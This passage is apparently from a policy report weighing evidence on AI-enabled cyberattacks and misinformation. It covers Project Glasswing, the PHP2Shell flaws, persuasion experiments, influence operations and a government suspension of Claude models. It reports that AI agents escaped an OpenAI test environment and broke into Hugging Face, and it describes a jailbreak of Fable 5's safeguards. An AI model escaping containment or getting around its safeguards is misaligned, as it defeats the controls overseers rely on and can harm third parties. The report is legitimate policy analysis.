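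## Evidence that AI helps defenders

Counts of attacks leave out those prevented because someone fixed the software first, and AI may have prevented many this way. Most of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defence before attackers had anything as good.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners with access to an unreleased AI model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It withheld the model from the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

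By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. This counts against the critics' view that AI is much like the bug-finding tools defenders already had.

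On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update under the same title that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it counts fixes as well as discoveries, and Firefox normally updates itself on users' machines.

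In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, including some in energy, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They had to meet its security requirements first. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. They also count flaws rather than prevented attacks. Fixing the 10,000 flaws prevented much less harm if attackers would never have found most of them. In the one example Anthropic gives of a loss the model helped prevent directly, a partner bank used it to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

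### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A newly found flaw remains dangerous until someone confirms it, writes and releases a fix, and users install that fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up these later steps. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The best data on the later steps cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The table combines Anthropic's May update with the May and November totals from its public dashboard. The May dashboard totals are as quoted by Openwall (2026), a software-security project.

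| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6-fold |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2-fold |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 | 6.5-fold |

The number of patches grew fastest, but it started so low that the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch still nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those months, the maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects, often as volunteers) received about 21 reports a day and patched about three.

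The figures for the two dates are not perfectly comparable. The November totals include flaws that other Claude models found, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company had recently removed many duplicate reports. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

In May, Anthropic also attributed the low number of patches to the fact that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. By November, those 90 days had passed. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch, leaving aside any duplicates.

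People still have to confirm the flaws that AI finds. Six outside security firms reproduce the problems that Claude reports and judge how serious they are. By November, the firms had given Anthropic verdicts on 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and had judged 94% of those to be real. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the firms review the most serious findings first, so the rest may be less reliable.

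Claude is worse at judging severity. In May, the reviewers confirmed that 62% of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were that serious. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people, and relying on the model's ratings would have led them to treat the other 38% of these flaws as more urgent than they were.

AI can also draft fixes, but how much this helps depends on who has to approve them. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Open-source maintainers took months to patch 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can change their own code, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic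 put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this average presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched.

Software makers have begun releasing more patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expected the number it releases each month to keep growing.

There is no similar evidence that AI has sped up patch installation. Organisations took longer to patch in 2025, before this surge began, according to Verizon's data, and they have to test each additional patch. CyberScoop reports that three security organisations jointly warned that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers with AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

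Finding flaws faster can leave users who are slow to install patches worse off. Attackers can study a patch to learn where the flaw was, and the automated system that Google described in November wrote its exploits by studying new patches. Someone who installs a patch two months late may have been safer while nobody knew about the flaw.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. In 2024, its first outside security audit in several years found a flaw in its core. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and each possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months, according to the PHP Foundation's account, reported by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first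 sparked alarm in August*. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, attributes the episode to long-standing technological debt, meaning old problems that developers had put off fixing.

AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported this flaw and a related one, and Calif developed working exploits. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation made the fix its top priority and released it 71 days after Calif's report.

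During those weeks it quietly gave the patches to the largest web hosts. The secrecy broke down at the end, when rumours spread on social media and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. On the morning of 21 October, according to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix before everyone else, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, limited access to theirs.

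Some attackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws as early as 17 October, days before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The dates fit that claim, but people had known about one of the flaws for two years, and AI's contribution there was to help show that it was dangerous.

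The mass attack that many people expected had not come by 26 October. By then, one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher elsewhere counted 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

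CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later confirmed that attackers were exploiting the PHP2Shell flaws, though the number of successful attacks was still unclear on 27 October (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted exploit to take over 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026), which appears to describe the same campaign, counts 24 firewalls and targets in four countries. Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026), published on 23 November, reports another flaw that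 reopened the attack path.

Even so, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* on 3 December whether the security industry had overreacted. Irei would probably not have asked this if attackers had broken into millions of websites.

### Which side the PHP case favours

So far the episode favours defenders, but less clearly than the absence of mass attacks suggests. Defenders had about two months' warning and used it to protect the hosts that run much of the web. Whittaker credits this coordination, but also luck, because the two flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been easier to exploit, the leaks in the last two days could have been disastrous.

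Four teams found the same flaws, which suggests that a defender who searches first removes much of what an attacker would have found.

Owners of old systems did much worse, because the patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) used versions that no longer get updates. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. The AI audits may have turned an obscure bug into a permanent danger for the owners of those systems.

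Without AI, the 2024 flaw might have stayed harmless for another ten years, or a spy agency might have worked out how to exploit it while PHP's developers were still debating the fix. The second outcome would have been much worse because nobody would have warned the hosts.

The case gives little support to restricting models. Several teams found the flaws using tools from more than one AI company, so withholding any single model would probably not have kept the flaws hidden. Advance notice and secrecy about the details protected people, and software makers had used both long before AI. PHP also needed more people to act on the warnings. The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant-funded security team in May, but Whittaker reports that bug reports kept rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

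### Could weaker models find the same flaws?

Withholding Mythos Preview makes sense only if attackers cannot find the same flaws with models they already have. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos Preview can find many flaws that an earlier model would miss. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, since the code had changed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But Mozilla had presumably fixed some of the easier flaws after the earlier search, which makes the later total more impressive.

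Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Companies made 2,100 patches with Opus 4.7, and researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with models from spring 2025. Both results support the claim that public models can find many vulnerabilities.

The evidence that small and open models help defenders is weaker. The model that Riegler and colleagues tested, which is small enough to run on a laptop, found almost no flaws without a system built to handle most of the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the large open-weight model, did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, but those ranges test the ability to take over a practice network, which is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw in millions of lines of real code.

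A fair test would give each model the whole program as it was before the patch, without hints, and count both the flaws it finds and its false alarms. Showing a model only the faulty function makes the task far easier, as hints did for ARTEMIS in the university study. The test would also have to use flaws that could not have appeared in the models' training data.

If weaker models can find most of the same flaws as the strongest one, withholding the strongest one does little to stop attackers, but defenders also lose little without it. Critics who say weaker models are just as good therefore cannot also say that restricted access leaves defenders badly exposed.

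### What restrictions cost defenders

Restrictions have stopped some defenders from using the best models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it made the model block cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged that this restriction would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was vetting security researchers for access to its own models in a similar way.

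So two companies were deciding which defenders got the best tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, a tiny share of those that write software or defend networks. Many of the rest, such as small clinics, buy their software, so they mainly need their suppliers to have access.

The exclusion does more harm to small software companies and independent researchers. In the PHP case, outside researchers convinced PHP's developers that the problem was urgent. A scheme that gave strong models only to the makers of important software could miss discoveries like this.

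Anthropic has since tried to reduce these drawbacks by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also planned to build the model into other companies' security products on the same principle. This approach suits companies that want to repair their own software better than it suits professional penetration testers, whose job is to show that a break-in would work.

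Anthropic has a programme that relaxes the safeguards for security professionals it has vetted. In October it divided the programme into three levels of access, all of which include its most capable models. Vetting takes time and may turn away honest people who lack credentials, but it burdens legitimate users much less than a ban would. Nobody can judge the remaining burden well without knowing how often the models refuse legitimate work and how often the people refused find another tool.

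The main reply to the objection is that defenders get no head start if attackers get the model on the same day. Anthropic makes this argument, which is sound as long as defenders finish enough repairs before attackers catch up.

Defenders had about seven months in this case, from early April, when Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview, to November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in that time. But at the start of November, about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch, and the security firms had yet to review most of the suspected flaws.

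A longer delay would have helped these maintainers, but so would more people to check reports and write patches. In August Anthropic announced another $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The credits can help maintainers draft and test patches, but cannot be used to pay volunteers.

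## Evidence on AI and misinformation

Many of the politicians who warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2023 warned about misinformation in the same speeches. AI-made falsehoods can do the damage these politicians feared only if someone produces them, they reach people, and they change what those people believe or do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* breaks the worry down in much the same way.

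AI has clearly made false content easy to produce. Anthropic described one person in Bangladesh who used a program to request fake news from Claude in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. About 100 batches produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, meant for livestreams aimed at rural party supporters with limited literacy. Many open-weight models could do this simple task, so a new frontier model adds almost no risk at this step.

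### Experiments on persuasion

Two large sets of experiments from December 2025 had people talk to an AI chatbot that argued for one side, and measured how far their views moved on a 100-point scale.

In a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* and earlier as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 people held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the gain at about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power.

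The most persuasive of the eight strategies tested was to give as much information as possible. According to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change, and a single message could contain more than 20 claims.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive chatbots also gave the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, told the magazine, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation is that a model asked for a great many facts runs out of accurate ones.

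The second set, published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), dealt with real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The US election experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The points measure how people rated the candidates, not the percentage who changed their vote.

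The chatbots' effects were larger than those usually found for video adverts, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Chatbots arguing for right-wing positions were less accurate, even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by about 12.9. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. AI also affected what people did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at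 raising real money for a charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

These experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but much weaker evidence about misinformation, because they do not show that the false claims caused the persuasion. A chatbot that made only true claims might persuade people about as well, and a rule against false content would not affect it.

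### From a paid conversation to an election

According to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics, partly because participants in the experiments were assigned to a conversation and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, a chatbot has no guaranteed audience because voters can close the window.

Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of the other side's voters to chat with its bot for six minutes (an invented figure). If each moves 3.9 points and a third of that lasts until election day, the average shift among the other side's voters is

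0.02 × 3.9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.03 points

A bot twice as persuasive would raise this to only 0.05 points, while reaching half of those voters would raise it to 0.65. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites a paper whose title makes the same point: "For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness".

Opinions about presidential candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about policy. The 12.9-point shift was on British policy questions, many of which people may have hardly thought about, and the 3.9-point shift was on Trump and Harris. The two studies used different models, though, which could also explain some of the difference. In a real campaign both sides can run chatbots, and their effects may partly cancel out.

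The best reason to worry anyway is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The developer of a popular chatbot already has an audience that a campaign would struggle to get. If the chatbot leaned towards one party, even a small effect per conversation could add up. This danger comes from the developer rather than from outsiders misusing its model, and the remedy would be to audit chatbots for political bias.

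### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected a flood of deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. Some appeared, such as a robocall in which a fake President Biden urged people not to vote in a primary. But the Social Science Research Council concluded that many of the predicted threats never appeared in large volumes and generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied.

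American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made ads, backed by about $20 million in spending. By 11 October it had found 220, backed by $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total for the midterms reached $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

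AI-made ads are still a small part of American political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) counted $463 million of spending on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times the total cost of AI-made ads up to then.

Not all of the $187 million was spent on misinformation. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others showed opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a made-up speech about God and gender.

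Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), from early September, found that 69% of the ads using AI had no AI disclaimer, and that these accounted for 78% of the spending. By October, the share of ads without a disclaimer was above 70%. The true share is probably higher, because the project finds some of its ads by searching for disclaimers and is more likely to miss ads that lack one.

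AI-generated political ads do not seem to have won the election for anyone. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of them, and Republicans lost heavily. Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked, won his race. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

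Talarico's win is good evidence that AI-made ads cannot outweigh everything else in an election, but it does not show that they had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Only a randomised trial could measure the effect.

Some researchers think the greater harm is indirect. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), one expert, Persily, worries more that dishonest politicians will dismiss real recordings as fakes than that fakes will fool people. Another, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, notes that an ad can affect people emotionally even when they know it is synthetic. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, fears that voters will stop believing anything. These harms are plausible, and election results would not reveal them, but the evidence for them so far is expert opinion rather than measurement.

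### How far influence operations got

Covert campaigns have had more trouble finding an audience than political parties have, since parties can buy airtime. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine operations that used Claude to manipulate public opinion, and grades eight of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Six. Anthropic made the attributions in the table.

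| Operation | What it made or ran with Claude's help | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Political marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets posing as ordinary citizens | One |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and profiles of voters | Two |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of a real activist, fake "average Iranians" | Two |
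| Fake-news producer in Bangladesh | 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts | Three |
| United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, testimony for the UN | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Stories and scripts for a radio station | Four |
| Russian state media staff | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |

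Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media organisations, which had radio stations and television channels long before they started using Claude. AI saved them staff time, but their audiences did not come from using it.

Even an operation graded Three may have had little effect. The Bangladeshi operation got that grade because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the accounts that posted them. The scale also measures only how far content spreads, not whether anyone believed it.

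Anthropic's figures may understate the problem, because the company closed some of the accounts before they could build an audience and cannot see how content is used after it leaves Claude. An operation running on an open-weight model would have had more time to grow.

The Iranian opposition case is the most worrying, although its grade was only Two. The group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. AI did best in conversation in the experiments, and the activist's contacts already trusted him. An operation like this could change the minds of a few important people without reaching a large audience.

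### Whether the pairing helps

The evidence on cyberattacks and the evidence on misinformation, the two halves of the policymakers' case, now look very different. AI agents have broken into real organisations and taken over a network built to keep them out. On misinformation, there is strong evidence that AI makes content cheaply and can persuade people who agree to talk to it, but little sign that it has reached enough people to change an election.

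The quality of the model also matters much more for cyberattacks than for persuasion. A single new generation of OpenAI's models was enough to beat AISI's hardest cyber range. Persuasion does not improve in such jumps if a tenfold increase in computing power adds only 1.6 points. Keeping the best model away from propagandists would therefore hinder them little, whereas keeping it away from hackers could put well-defended targets out of their reach for some months.

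The rules on AI-generated political media differ from the main proposals on cyber risk. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that by June 2026 more than 30 US states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* counted sixteen in 2024. Most of the laws require a label, and a few states ban some deepfakes. Social media platforms also have their own disclosure rules. The main proposals on cyber risk would instead have developers test their models, secure their test environments or limit who gets access.

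Rules on AI misinformation and rules on AI hacking address different problems. Labeling a campaign video does not protect a hospital with an unpatched server, and testing models for hacking ability would not have stopped the Paxton ad, which came from a known candidate and did not require a dangerous model.

Rules on misinformation also face a harder legal objection than rules on cyber capability. The US Constitution protects much false political speech, and a government that decides which political claims are deceptive can use that power against its opponents. Rules on cyber capability have some of this problem too, since some American courts have treated computer code as speech, but requiring tests of whether a model can break into a network does not involve judging anyone's opinions.

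Labels may not work. Brennen, a researcher interviewed by Jackson (2026), said that voters typically don't notice them. Brennen would prefer rules against deception that apply equally to AI, Photoshop and actors. Laws against hacking already apply regardless of the tool used, but this approach is more convincing for campaign ads than for hacking, because an ad's sponsor is usually known and can be sued, while a ransomware gang is often anonymous and abroad.

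Adding misinformation to the argument from cyber risk therefore weakens that argument. Legislators who remember that the wave of deepfakes predicted for 2024 didn't happen may also discount the warning about hackers, although the evidence for that warning is much better. Legislators may also pass a labelling law and believe they have dealt with AI.

AI-enabled hacking and covert influence operations do overlap in how developers can detect them. Anthropic found the spies, criminals and propagandists by monitoring accounts on its own systems, and shared what it learned with other companies. A duty on developers to report serious misuse could cover both problems without requiring the government to rule on what is true.

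## What governments have done so far, and what followed

Requiring AI developers to report misuse is one of the lighter rules a government can impose. In June 2026 the US government went much further and issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for almost three weeks. Government actions like these are the best available test of the argument's third premise, that some regulation of AI would reduce the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. They have clearly changed what developers do, but it is much harder to tell whether they have prevented any attacks.

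### From deregulation to a classified test

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration spent its first year removing other AI safety measures. By early May 2026, the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model before its release but have no power to stop it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributes the administration's change of course in 2026 to models that could find security flaws very quickly, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

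In May, the White House abandoned a draft order that included a 90-day review. On 2 June, Trump signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

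Thirty days is plenty of time to run a test like AISI's Zero Energy range, but not to build one, which took AISI five months. The review can therefore work only if the government has hard tests ready before it receives the model.

The review also delays defenders, because the trusted partners wait while the government conducts it. If the review doesn't slow open-weight developers, a full 30 days of waiting uses up 14% to 25% of the partners' head start of 4 to 7 months. If those developers catch up mainly by copying the outputs of released models, the review delays them too, and the partners lose less of their head start.

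About half of the order deals with defence, which critics of model regulation would welcome. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. A backlog of flaws to confirm and patch has built up since Project Glasswing began, so the clearinghouse could help a lot. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

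### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used a compulsory power ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the voluntary scheme was due.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. On the evening of 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

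The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The directive gave no details of the national security concern.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. In effect, it was arguing that the jailbreak added no marginal risk. It also said that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

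That is a good reply if the jailbreak could do nothing more than the demonstration showed. The government could have answered that a demonstration shows only the minimum a jailbreak can do. A trick that gets past the safeguards to find easy flaws might also work for finding hard ones, which GPT-5.5 would miss. Settling this would have required running the same method on difficult targets with several models, and neither side has published such a test.

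The jailbreak was also a strange reason to suspend Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new. The government may have had another concern, such as foreign access to a model this capable, but did not explain one publicly.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Riegler and colleagues report that government testers had by then judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic agreed to conditions on detecting security risks, reporting malicious activity and working on common standards. CyberScoop reported that the deal also included new guardrails and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for misuse). It is therefore unclear whether the testers were praising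 the original safeguards, which would suggest that the suspension was a mistake, or improved ones, which would suggest that it achieved something.

### What the suspension can show

The June suspension looks like a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, and researchers compare the two groups. A government removed a powerful model from the market overnight and then allowed it back. Riegler and colleagues treat this as roughly a natural experiment on how governments measure danger. The suspension is much less useful for studying whether restrictions reduce cyberattacks.

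The effect on attacks is hard to measure, partly because everyone lost access at once. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign nationals, as the directive required, American customers would have been a comparison group. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few criminals could have come to depend on it. If 2% of attackers were using it, and half of them switched to another model the same day while the rest stopped attacking (these figures are invented), attacks would have fallen by 1%, too little to distinguish from normal weekly variation.

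The limited evidence suggests that attackers lost very little. None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September misuse report involved Fable or Mythos, and the company's less capable models stayed online throughout.

The losses to everyone else are easier to identify, though nobody seems to have calculated the total. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 three days after getting it. Anthropic's foreign staff could not use their own company's best models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and advised that AI developers and their customers would have to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. European customers also learned that Washington could cut off their access without warning, which will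 worry officials, including those at the ESRB, who want European banks to have these models for defence.

The timing formula from earlier gives a rough idea of what the suspension would have had to achieve. Suppose again that a $10 billion attack has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and that suspending the two models averts 10% of that risk while it lasts. Over 19 days, the benefit is

0.10 × 0.05 × $10 billion × 19/365 ≈ $2.6 million

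If 100 million people lost access, an average loss of more than about 2.6 cents per person would outweigh the suspension's benefit. The 10% is a guess, and probably a generous one for a model with close substitutes. On these assumptions, the suspension itself is very hard to justify. The best argument for it is that it led to lasting improvements. If better safeguards averted even 1% of the same risk for a full year, they would be worth another $5 million.

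The most useful result of the episode may be the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted soon afterwards and is developing with its Glasswing partners. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, the scale scores a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expertise. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the jailbreak that caused the suspension would have scored 0.

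A shared scale like this would have given the two sides something to test in June. But a government should be careful about adopting one written by the companies it applies to. The scale also uses public tools as its baseline, so increasingly serious jailbreaks would score zero as public models improve.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government suspended Anthropic's models. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing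 System* recounts both events.

The 12 days of limited access were a small experiment in staged access, but no one has published a count of the flaws the partners found or fixed in that time. The period was probably too short for most organisations to benefit, since Verizon found that the median time to patch known flaws was 43 days. Software makers work faster, and a few may have fixed serious flaws before the public launch.

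On 8 July, the day news of the clearance came out, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and went on to break into Hugging Face. Some of them were running GPT-5.6 Sol. The government had concentrated on who could use the model after its release, but agents used it in a real break-in during a test, before anyone outside OpenAI had misused it. Keeping GPT-5.6 from the public for another month would not have prevented the break-in.

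### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary scheme in early August and decided not to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on 4 August and told them the scheme would stay private. The public's information about it therefore comes from people who attended the briefing or spoke to someone who did.

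*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where the developer logs access in detail and limits its own employees' use. This last rule is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, since it covers the model before release. But it seems to apply only once a developer has submitted a nearly finished model, and OpenAI's agents had been sharing tips since early May, while the company was testing an unreleased model.

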